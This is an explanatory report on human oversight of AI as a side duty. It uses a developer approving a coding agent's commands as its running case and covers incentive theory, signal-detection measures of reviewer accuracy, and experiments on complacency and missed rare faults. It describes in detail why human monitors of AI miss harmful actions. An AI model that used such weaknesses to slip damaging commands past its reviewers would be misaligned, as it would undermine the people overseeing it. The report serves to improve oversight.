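# AI Oversight as a Side Duty for Reviewers Judged on Output

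## What does it mean for oversight to be a side duty?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Often those people have other work to finish. Consider a software developer who has until Friday to deliver a new payments page. She is building it with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on her computer to carry out a task she has described in ordinary language. Her agent is Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, and she runs it in Manual mode. In that mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program pauses before most actions that change a file, run a command or reach the network, and waits for her approval. (In recent versions a second AI model reviews the actions by default, but developers can choose Manual mode and employers can turn the automatic review off.)

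The prompt on her screen shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the exact command. In Anthropic's example, she has four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands of this kind; yes, and switch to automatic review; or no. The first three let the agent carry on. A no without a comment ends the agent's turn, and she then has to work out what to tell it next. On Friday her manager will see whether the payments page works, but nobody will know whether she read the fortieth command before approving it unless that command did visible damage.

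Approving commands is a *side duty* for her, a task that a person must do but is not mainly hired, measured or rewarded for. Her *primary job*, the work her employer mainly judges her on, is the payments page. A side duty can still take up many hours. A developer who spends half the week approving an agent's actions oversees it as a side duty if their promotion depends on features delivered. Many primary jobs also have a *throughput target*, a goal stated as items finished or time per item, such as patients seen in a day.

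*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the agent's user as playing several roles at once. She pursues her own goal with the system while granting permissions, judging the accuracy of its choices and trying to foresee where each step will lead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill, as a radiologist does when she corrects the AI tool she reads scans with. But it defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must explicitly assign to people and train them for. The developer's case hardly meets that condition, because she acquired her oversight duty by installing a program.

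### Two arrangements

Checking is one task among several for the developer, as it is for a doctor who prescribes through hospital software and has to deal with its warnings while patients wait. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as typically either domain experts, who know enough to judge whether an output is right, or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Most domain experts were hired to work in their domain, so an organisation that wants domain experts to check outputs will tend to rely on people whose primary job is something else.

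Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Annotators are paid to label data or rate AI outputs, often so that a company can train a model on the results. Unlike the developer, both may be *dedicated reviewers*, people whose primary job is checking. But their employer can count decisions per hour more easily than it can measure accuracy. To find out whether a decision was right, someone has to make it again, more slowly, and then settle any disagreement. As a result, everyone expects accuracy but few measure it, much as with the developer's command approvals.

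The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes moderators at subcontractors who must assess flagged material within seconds. The EDPS also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but their performance targets favoured the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

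The two arrangements need different fixes. The developer could give the agent her full attention if her employer relieved her of work on the payments page for an afternoon, but a moderator has no other task to set aside.

### Three possible causes

Suppose the developer approves a command that deletes customer records. She may have had too little reason to read it, which is the explanation from *weak incentives*. Her employer rewards her for finishing the page and not for approving commands carefully, so reading them takes time from rewarded work and brings her little benefit. She still has some incentive to read them, since a wrecked database would be her problem too.

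Perhaps she cared a good deal and looked straight at the command, but she was thinking about the page layout. This is *divided attention*, in which the competing task uses up the concentration that checking needs, even if the person wants to check well. Or perhaps she was motivated and focused but had only four seconds to read a command that takes thirty to understand. Then the cause is *too little time per item*.

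Each explanation points to a different remedy. Rewards for catching faults address weak incentives, protected review periods address divided attention, and a lighter quota or more staff address the shortage of time. An employer who picks the wrong remedy may spend a lot without improving oversight. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one condition while holding the others fixed, for instance by paying reviewers for each fault they catch without altering the time limit or the other work. Outside the laboratory, the conditions tend to change together. For example, a Friday deadline makes finishing more valuable, keeps the developer's attention on the page, and shortens each pause.

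Time is particularly hard to interpret because a log of response times looks much the same whether reviewers are forced to hurry or choose to. A quota of ten seconds per item forces a reviewer to hurry, whereas a developer might answer in two seconds because she would rather be coding.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisors could override it. According to the EDPS, the advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The number of overrides therefore cannot show whether an advisor who left a wrong classification in place lacked the time, the skill or the courage to change it.

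Skill and information also limit what a reviewer can catch. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must be able to notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. If the prompt leaves out the fact that would expose a dangerous command, even a rested, well-paid developer with an hour to spare may approve it. The fair comparison is therefore with the same reviewer under better conditions, because comparing her with a perfect reviewer would blame the job for missed faults that nobody in her position could have found.

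### How to measure the quality of checking

A reviewer either stops or accepts each item, which is either faulty or sound. Stopping a faulty item is a *catch*, accepting a faulty item is a *missed error*, and stopping a sound item is a *false alarm*. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items the reviewer stops, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items the reviewer stops, and the *approval rate* is the share of all items the reviewer accepts. Approval rate is the easiest to collect, because a computer can count clicks without anyone knowing which items were faulty, but it is a poor guide to how well someone reviews.

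In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 AI outputs, 20 are faulty. A careful reviewer stops 16 of the faulty outputs, a hurried reviewer stops 3, and neither stops a sound one. For comparison, the table also includes a reviewer who stops 16 outputs picked at random, with results averaged over many tries, and one who approves everything.

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs stopped | False alarms | Missed errors | Catch rate | Approval rate |
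|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% | 98.4% |
| Hurried | 3 | 0 | 17 | 15% | 99.7% |
| Stops 16 at random | 0.32 | 15.68 | 19.68 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The hurried reviewer lets through more than four times as many faults as the careful one, but their approval rates differ by 1.3 percentage points. The random reviewer has the same approval rate as the careful one and catches almost no faults.

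The arithmetic behind this is short. Write p for the share of items that are faulty, H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F.

When p is 2%, raising the catch rate by ten points lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 points, while raising the false-alarm rate by ten points lowers it by 9.8. So when faults are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often a reviewer stops sound work. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is consistent with diligent review if about 3% of the commands deserved refusal.

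In the worked example somebody already knows which 20 outputs are faulty, but in ordinary work nobody does, and a missed error goes unnoticed until it causes trouble. One way to measure how well a reviewer catches errors is to plant *seeded errors*, known faults placed among the real items, and count how many the reviewer stops. (Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries.) Counting activity is no substitute because, as *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) points out, a user can go on prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention.

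Catch rate has a weakness of its own, which is that a reviewer who stops everything scores 100%. A test that scores only catches rewards suspicion, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring false alarms as well. The paper borrows its measures from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, had already applied the theory to overseers looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity, written d′, is

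d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], gives the reviewer's reluctance to stop things: the higher it is, the stronger the evidence has to be.

A false-alarm rate of exactly zero makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count and one to each total, so the careful reviewer's catch rate becomes 16.5/21 and both reviewers' false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/981. Sensitivity is then about 4.1 for the careful reviewer and 2.3 for the hurried one. These estimates are somewhat unreliable, because a reviewer exactly as sharp as the careful one, but far more reluctant to interrupt, could also catch 3 faults and raise no false alarms. Without any false alarms, we cannot tell whether a reviewer failed to notice faults or was unwilling to report them. A test with harder sound items, on which reviewers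 do sometimes raise false alarms, has a better chance of separating the two.

This matters for telling the causes apart, because incentives act directly on reluctance. Under the theory, a reviewer who wants the best expected result should stop an item when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a faulty item than from a sound one:

[(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)].

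With 2% of items faulty, the first factor is 49. If a missed fault and a false alarm matter equally, the reviewer should require evidence that is 49 times as likely if the item is faulty as if it is sound. If a missed fault matters 49 times as much, the evidence need only be equally likely in both cases. The developer and her employer may set the second factor very differently. A false alarm takes up her own time before Friday, while much of the harm from a missed error falls on customers and colleagues, so she can sensibly set her threshold higher than the company would want. Distraction and haste lower her sensitivity rather than raise her threshold. The two effects overlap, though, because someone with little reason to look also gathers less evidence, which lowers sensitivity too.

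### Automation bias, complacency and scalable oversight

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. A doctor who assumes that a prescription is safe because no warning appeared makes the first kind of mistake, called an omission error. A developer who merges broken code because an AI agent reported success makes the second, a commission error.

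*Automation complacency* is checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants. Infrequent checks can be sensible if the machine rarely fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both phenomena, reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The developer's week is much like this. *Approval fatigue* is a narrower term for paying less attention to permission requests as they accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses it for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

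None of these labels identifies a cause by itself. A developer who trusts the agent too much and one who wants to go home may approve the same bad command, and an observer could call either of them biased.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI whose work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition from Amodei and colleagues (2016), cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), concerns how to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. The 2026 paper adds that its writers know of no literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes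 of AI output. Those volumes determine the *review load*, the number of items needing review multiplied by the time each one needs.

In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that scalable oversight methods turn a question people cannot judge reliably into a simpler one that they can. In a debate, for example, two strong models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, which may be easier than answering the question alone. The person does less of the work, but the rest depends on their judgment. If a judge skims the exchange and picks the more fluent side, the verdict looks the same as a careful one, and developers who train a model on such verdicts train the mistake into it. AISI lists limited attention as a source of systematic error in human ratings.

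Better AI help does not remove the dependence on human judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a potential trap in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgement to be confident that the AI remains reliable there. A company that runs many debates also needs people to judge them. If it pays those judges per debate and rarely checks their verdicts, they are in the same position as the moderator.

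## Why does rewarding output draw effort away from checking?

Economics has a well-known formal version of the weak-incentives explanation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even where their employer could measure output and pay for it. Theorists had mostly studied workers with a single task, for whom the main argument against paying by results is that results depend partly on luck, which makes income risky. But most jobs involve several tasks, so pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

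In this literature, the *agent* is the person who does the work and the *principal* is whoever pays for it. Because this report also discusses AI agents, *worker* and *employer* are clearer.

### The model

Suppose a worker gives an amount of attention t₁ to production and t₂ to checking. In the version of the model most relevant here, the personal cost of this effort is C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total and rises faster as the total grows. An hour of checking is therefore exactly as tiring as an hour of production, and each hour spent on one makes the next hour of the other more tiring.

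The employer benefits from both tasks but cannot see how the worker divides her attention. For each task he sees only a signal, which in the simplest case is

xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is random noise with variance σᵢ². A content moderator's decisions per hour are a signal with almost no noise. Complaints from users are a very noisy signal of how carefully she decided. If the employer has no measure at all, the variance is infinite.

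Pay depends on the signals:

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂.

Here β is a fixed salary, and α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which the employer rewards measured production and measured checking. The worker dislikes risk, so if the noise in the two signals is independent, the job is worth

β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

to her, where r is the strength of her dislike. Because of the last term, an employer cannot cheaply attach a large reward to a poor measure. The worker's income would swing with luck, and he would have to pay her extra to accept that.

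An hour of either task takes her the same effort, so whenever α₁ is larger than α₂, she gains by moving hours from checking to production until she does no checking. She will do both only if the two rates are equal. If the employer cannot measure checking, α₂ is in effect zero, and she will give all her attention to production if it carries any positive reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers will put in some effort without a bonus, up to a limit they call t̄, because they like working or at least do not mind it. Without this assumption, no one in the model would do unmeasured work. On a fixed salary, a worker puts in t̄ and is willing to divide it between the tasks as the employer asks, because she gains nothing by favouring either one.

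### When a flat wage is the best contract

This leads to Proposition 1, which Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate with home remodelling. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finishes on time, but can hardly measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her. If she pays a bonus for speed, the builder puts all his effort into speed and the job is worthless. If she penalises speed, he stops working on it and does less in total. With a flat fee, he supplies total effort t̄ and splits it as she likes, so the flat fee is best.

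The result holds even if the builder does not mind risk and the homeowner can measure his speed perfectly. Being able to measure something accurately is therefore not enough reason to reward it. Holmström (2016) draws this lesson for employers in general in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

The case against rewarding output depends largely on the assumption that checking is essential. If unchecked work is still valuable, the employer may do better to reward production, get more total effort and accept that nobody checks. A company whose software bugs are cheap to fix could reasonably choose that, but it would be a worse choice for a company whose developers approve commands that can delete customer records.

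The all-or-nothing result also depends on the two tasks competing hour for hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula for the best reward on production when the employer cannot measure checking but the worker does some anyway:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more production and a little more checking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task becomes as the worker does more of the other. If C₁₂ is zero, the employer can set the production reward without considering checking. If C₁₂ is positive, the employer should subtract the value of the checking that the reward displaces, and if that value is large enough, the best reward is zero or negative. If C₁₂ is negative, doing more of one task makes the other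 less tiring, so rewarding production also increases checking.

### An illustration with a 40-hour week

A simple example, which is not Holmstrom and Milgrom's, shows the size of effect to expect when some checking survives. A developer divides 40 hours between production and checking so as to maximise

a·ln(production hours) + b·ln(checking hours).

The weight a stands for everything that makes production worthwhile to her, including her employer's rewards, and b is the equivalent for checking. The logarithm makes each extra hour on a task worth less than the one before. At the best split, another hour would be worth the same on either task, so checking gets 40·b/(a + b) hours.

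| Weight on production (a) | Weight on checking (b) | Production hours | Checking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 36 | 4 |
| 19 | 1 | 38 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 32 | 8 |

Raising a from 9 to 19 halves her checking time but adds only two hours, or about 6%, to production. A manager who tracks production alone would see a small gain and no loss.

If an AI agent also gives her more to check, she has even less time for each item. If she goes from checking 120 items in four hours to checking 240 in two, her time per item falls from two minutes to 30 seconds. Part of that drop would come from her moving hours away from checking in response to the rewards.

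The effect is milder in this example than in the original model, because the logarithm makes the first minutes of checking so valuable to her that she never stops checking entirely. The example also shows how many hours she spends checking, not what share of faults she catches. If she finds most faults in the first hour, cutting her checking time from four hours to two may lower that share only slightly.

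### Two ways to get more checking

An employer who wants the developer to spend eight hours checking instead of four can raise b from 1 to 2.25 or lower a from 9 to 4. Holmstrom and Milgrom identify these two options: rewarding the neglected task, or weakening the rewards for the tasks that compete with it.

To reward checking directly, a company has to measure it, and a bad measure gives workers a reason to raise their scores without checking well. Holmström gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily and rewarded them for selling more products to each customer. As the bank tightened its goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from the accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. A company that paid reviewers for each item they stopped would risk something similar, since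 reviewers could always increase their pay by stopping items that had nothing wrong with them.

Better measurement makes checking cheaper to reward. If the employer uses seeded errors to estimate each reviewer's catch rate, he gets a less noisy measure of checking and can reward it more strongly without making pay depend too much on luck. He can then also keep a stronger reward on production, because the reward for checking offsets its pull on reviewers' effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding any one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure.

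The alternative is to reward output less, for example by giving delivered features less weight in promotions. The employer then doesn't need to measure checking, but workers may put in less effort overall. According to Holmström, how well this works depends on how strongly the tasks compete for the worker's time.

Employers can also remove the competing activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss rules against personal telephone calls at work, which are easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2% of the working day. They expect more such rules where employers cannot measure performance well, and they see much of bureaucracy as a response to that difficulty. For a developer, the equivalent is a review period in which she may not work on her own features. Such a period would help whether her problem was weak incentives or divided attention, so if her catch rate improved, her employer still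 would not know which was the cause.

### Who should do the checking

Holmstrom and Milgrom then ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. Under their Proposition 5, the employer should never make the two jointly responsible for a task, that is, make both workers' pay depend on how it turns out.

Suppose two people both review the same 40 files, each spending half an hour on every file, and their bonuses depend on all 40 results. If they split the files instead, each person can review 20 files for an hour each. Every file still gets an hour of attention in total, and each person still works 20 hours. But each person's bonus now depends on 20 noisy results instead of 40, so they bear less risk for the same work and the employer has to compensate them for less risk.

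The argument requires that the tasks be small, the employer be free to group them, the measurement errors be independent, the workers dislike risk, and one worker's attention be a perfect substitute for the other's. The last condition fits checking badly. People usually ask for a second reviewer because she may notice something the first would have missed however long he looked. In the model, sharing a duty is wasteful only because of the extra risk, since the pay rates are high enough to keep each worker from leaving the duty to the other.

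Proposition 6 shows that if one worker puts in more total effort than the other, the employer should give her all the tasks that are easiest to measure and give her colleague all those that are hardest to measure. The harder-working person needs a higher rate of pay per unit of effort, and needs it on all her tasks, because she would neglect any that paid less. The risk from a noisy measure grows with the square of the pay rate, so hard-to-measure tasks add less risk when the person on the lower rate does them. Proposition 7 shows that the employer should create this inequality even between identical workers, giving less strenuous work and weaker performance pay to the one who takes the hard-to-measure tasks.

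For oversight, this favours a separate reviewing job with little or no performance pay, which would let developers keep strong rewards for delivery. The assumptions are much the same as for Proposition 5, but the conclusion now depends mostly on the freedom to regroup tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates that freedom, because employers cannot always separate quality from output. A moderator's speed and accuracy are part of the same decision, so no employer can assign them to different people. A dedicated reviewer has no other work competing for her time, but she must still trade speed against care. Patent examiners, for example, review full time and still work to quotas. The argument for a flat wage therefore applies again within such a job, because a throughput target draws effort away from care.

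### Evidence from workplaces

The model is hard to test because the researcher has to observe unrewarded work that the employer cannot see. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a study of 126 workers doing simple jobs, such as packaging clocks and alarm devices, at five factories in Fujian, south-eastern China. The factories recorded how many units each worker made but inspected at most 5% of the products and did not trace faults to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and noted who had made it.

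After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target and one round with only a letter of encouragement, in random order. In one typical session, the bonus averaged about 40% of a day's base pay. Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised hourly output by 16% and the defect rate by 72%.

Defects were rare to begin with. Workers made 0.9% of possible mistakes in the baseline period, 1.2% in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round. The percentage estimate is also fragile, because about a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects and the researchers had to add a tiny constant before taking logarithms, although they report that its size did not matter. The number of good units still rose, so a clock manufacturer might accept the extra defects, but an employer might not if missed errors cost far more than a faulty clock.

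In the letter round, output rose by about 9% over the baseline without a bonus. The average defect rate rose too, but that increase disappeared when the researchers compared each worker with his or her own baseline. So people could work somewhat faster without making more mistakes, which suggests that incentives, rather than speed itself, draw effort away from checking. This evidence is not conclusive, because the bonus made people speed up by much more than the letter did.

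The loss of quality also depended on how the factory already paid its workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and roughly doubled the defect rate. Among workers on piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and the defect rate did not change significantly. In the journal version of the experiment, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again found a statistically significant loss of quality only in the flat-wage group. They suggest that piece-rate workers had little room left to respond to the bonus. Piece-rate workers were not necessarily careful, because under the theory they would have given up some quality before the experiment began. By the same reasoning, a new throughput bonus would do the most damage among salaried reviewers, while for a developer whose career already depends on delivery, much of the damage may have happened earlier.

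Many other studies have found small effects or none. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) call the evidence for the standard prediction mixed. In their experiments, workers on piece rates did better-quality work than workers on a flat wage. Hong and colleagues list further cases. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming the other results researchers measured. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal found that performance pay in American health plans did not noticeably affect either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care.

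Hong and colleagues argue that the difference often depends on whether anyone can see the unrewarded work. In one of the same Chinese factories, Hossain and List had earlier offered a quantity bonus for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor studied academic referees, whose work is close to the checking discussed here. When a journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they reported sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were no worse, but their reports to the authors, who did not, became slightly shorter. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. The teaching results could also mean that doing one task made the other easier, so that C₁₂ was negative.

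Corporate disasters are weaker evidence, because people look for bad incentives after something has gone wrong, and a single accident can't show how often those incentives cause harm. Holmström thinks that pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive probably contributed to its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is easy to measure, while a slightly late repair to a backup system seems to carry little risk on any particular day. Leaving an AI's command unread also seems to carry little risk.

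### What keeps people checking anyway

Many people check carefully without any reward, and professional pride is one reason. The model can accommodate pride because Holmstrom and Milgrom allow workers to get private benefits from activities such as personal business, with each extra hour worth less than the last. If checking brings such a benefit, the worker keeps checking until another minute of it is worth no more to her than the reward for another minute of production. She therefore does some checking out of pride, but does less of it when the reward for production rises.

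Reputation encourages checking only to the extent that other people can see the checking or its results. Holmström observes that employees who want appreciation or promotion respond to whatever their superiors notice, so career ambitions can distort attention in the same way as bonuses. A developer who wants to impress her manager will probably put her effort into the payments page. Accountability trials test whether making reviewers answer for their decisions changes this.

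Liability makes people bear the consequences of the faults they let through. In a study by Lazear that Hong and colleagues cite, workers who installed car windscreens on piece rates had to redo any faulty installation at their own expense. Liability is harder to apply to reviewers of AI systems. A cracked or leaking windscreen soon comes back to the person who fitted it, but a bad approval may cause no trouble for months and then look like the AI system's fault or bad luck.

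The model also leaves out much of the benefit of having one person do both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that treating attention as one interchangeable supply excludes activities that make each other easier. The developer who asked for the payments page knows what the agent's commands are meant to achieve, but a separate reviewer would have to spend time finding out. Having someone else do the checking could improve incentives but still lower the catch rate, which is a reason to test separate reviewing roles before relying on Proposition 6.

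The same simplification ignores the concentration a worker loses when she switches tasks. In the model, she can move any amount of attention between tasks without loss, so four hours of checking count as four hours of concentration, even if they come as several hundred interruptions while the developer is thinking about something else.

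## What does a second task do to people's ability to notice errors?

Aviation researchers measured this loss of concentration directly, because automation had left pilots watching systems they once operated by hand. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people performed a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They manually kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel, while an automated monitor checked the engine for malfunctions and corrected the ones it detected. Participants were supposed to notice any it missed and step in.

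In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) varied how reliable the monitor was. Its reliability stayed constant for two groups, dealing with 56.25% of malfunctions for one and 87.5% for the other. For a third group, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

Participants doing all three tasks caught 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When their only task was watching the engine, they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

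The less reliable machine may even have given the better overall result. At a constant 87.5%, the monitor left 12.5% of malfunctions to people who missed about two-thirds of them, so roughly 8% of all malfunctions went uncorrected. The alternating monitor left about 28% to people who missed fewer than a fifth, so only about 5% went uncorrected. (This assumes that the 33% catch rate applies to the high-reliability group on its own. Prinzel reports that the two constant groups did equally badly.)

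This is the closest laboratory test of oversight as a side duty. Participants do manual tasks that need constant attention while also checking a machine's work on a separate task, and no alarm sounds when the machine is wrong. Removing the manual tasks changes neither the gauges nor the skill needed to read them, so the low catch rate cannot be due to a lack of skill or an unclear display.

Divided attention is the obvious explanation, but weak incentives may have contributed even without any bonus. The participant can see at once when she has neglected the marker, because it drifts off target, but a neglected gauge looks the same as before, so she may have put her effort into the marker. The size of the effect may not carry over to the developer's work, because reading a gauge takes only a glance, while the developer may need half a minute to understand a command.

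### Rarer failures, practice and expertise

Even the better monitor in the 1993 experiment missed one malfunction in eight. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail just once per session, and only about half of the participants with several tasks noticed the failure.

In a 1997 experiment that Prinzel describes, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people were already looking. Participants still missed failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training on a similar simulation, and again found more complacency when the automation was constantly and highly reliable.

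An earlier single-task experiment turned out differently. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked people to do a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that failed twice in two hours. Prinzel reports that participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the short session and the lack of other tasks had kept complacency from developing.

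Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces complacency to this competition between manual and automated tasks for the operator's attention. As long as nothing goes visibly wrong, the operator has no reason to turn back to the machine. The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. An employer therefore cannot assume that senior developers are immune, or that a reminder to read carefully will be enough.

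### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewers who have only one task can also miss faults because the faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call the share of images that contain a target the target's *prevalence*, and the rise in misses when that share is low the *low-prevalence effect*.

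In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people looking for tools among toys, fruit and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the results. Sensitivity (d′) and reluctance to report a target (c) are calculated from the average rates in the group that could not correct answers.

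| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | d′ | c | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

In the group without corrections, misses tripled although sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, stayed the same. People became more reluctant to report a tool. Some of that reluctance is optimal under signal detection theory, because a rare target calls for stronger evidence. With this sensitivity, someone minimising the expected harm from mistakes would raise c, the criterion for reporting a tool, by about 1.0 as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%. These people raised it by about 0.8. The estimates are rough because each false-alarm rate is based on only a handful of false alarms.

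The corrections suggest that much of this was habit rather than considered judgement. At 2% prevalence, people who could correct their answers missed 27% of tools at first and 10% after corrections. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that they had often seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". The effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant in this group, although with only ten people, the rise in misses from 4% to 10% could still be real. A chance to undo an approval could help the developer in the same way, but not if the damage is irreversible, as with customer records she cannot restore.

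Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare, although the evidence is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They note that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas participants in their own study took less than three seconds per image. But in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert mammogram readers missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, and only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses, and adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect.

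Some kinds of fault can be much rarer than faults overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a developer who often sees failed tests may be good at spotting them but poor at spotting the one command in a thousand that sends data to the wrong place.

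### Time, attention or reward?

Slowing people down has reduced misses surprisingly little, although haste seems a likely cause of them. People answer faster when targets are rare, and in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, answers leading up to a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a catch. But when Wolfe and colleagues gave searchers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the tickets may have distracted people, or led them to wait before starting to search. Similarly, if a rule makes the developer wait five seconds before approving a command, she might spend that time thinking about the payments page instead of checking the command.

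Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several. In one, an eye tracker showed searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly.

People may miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little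 to their predictions of who would miss a target.

Dewis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well, since several of their statistical models fitted about equally well and two decades of research point to other causes. The evidence also relies on people's own reports of what they were thinking. When no target was present, people whose minds were wandering took slightly longer to answer, so a long pause before an approval in a log is weak evidence that the reviewer was careful.

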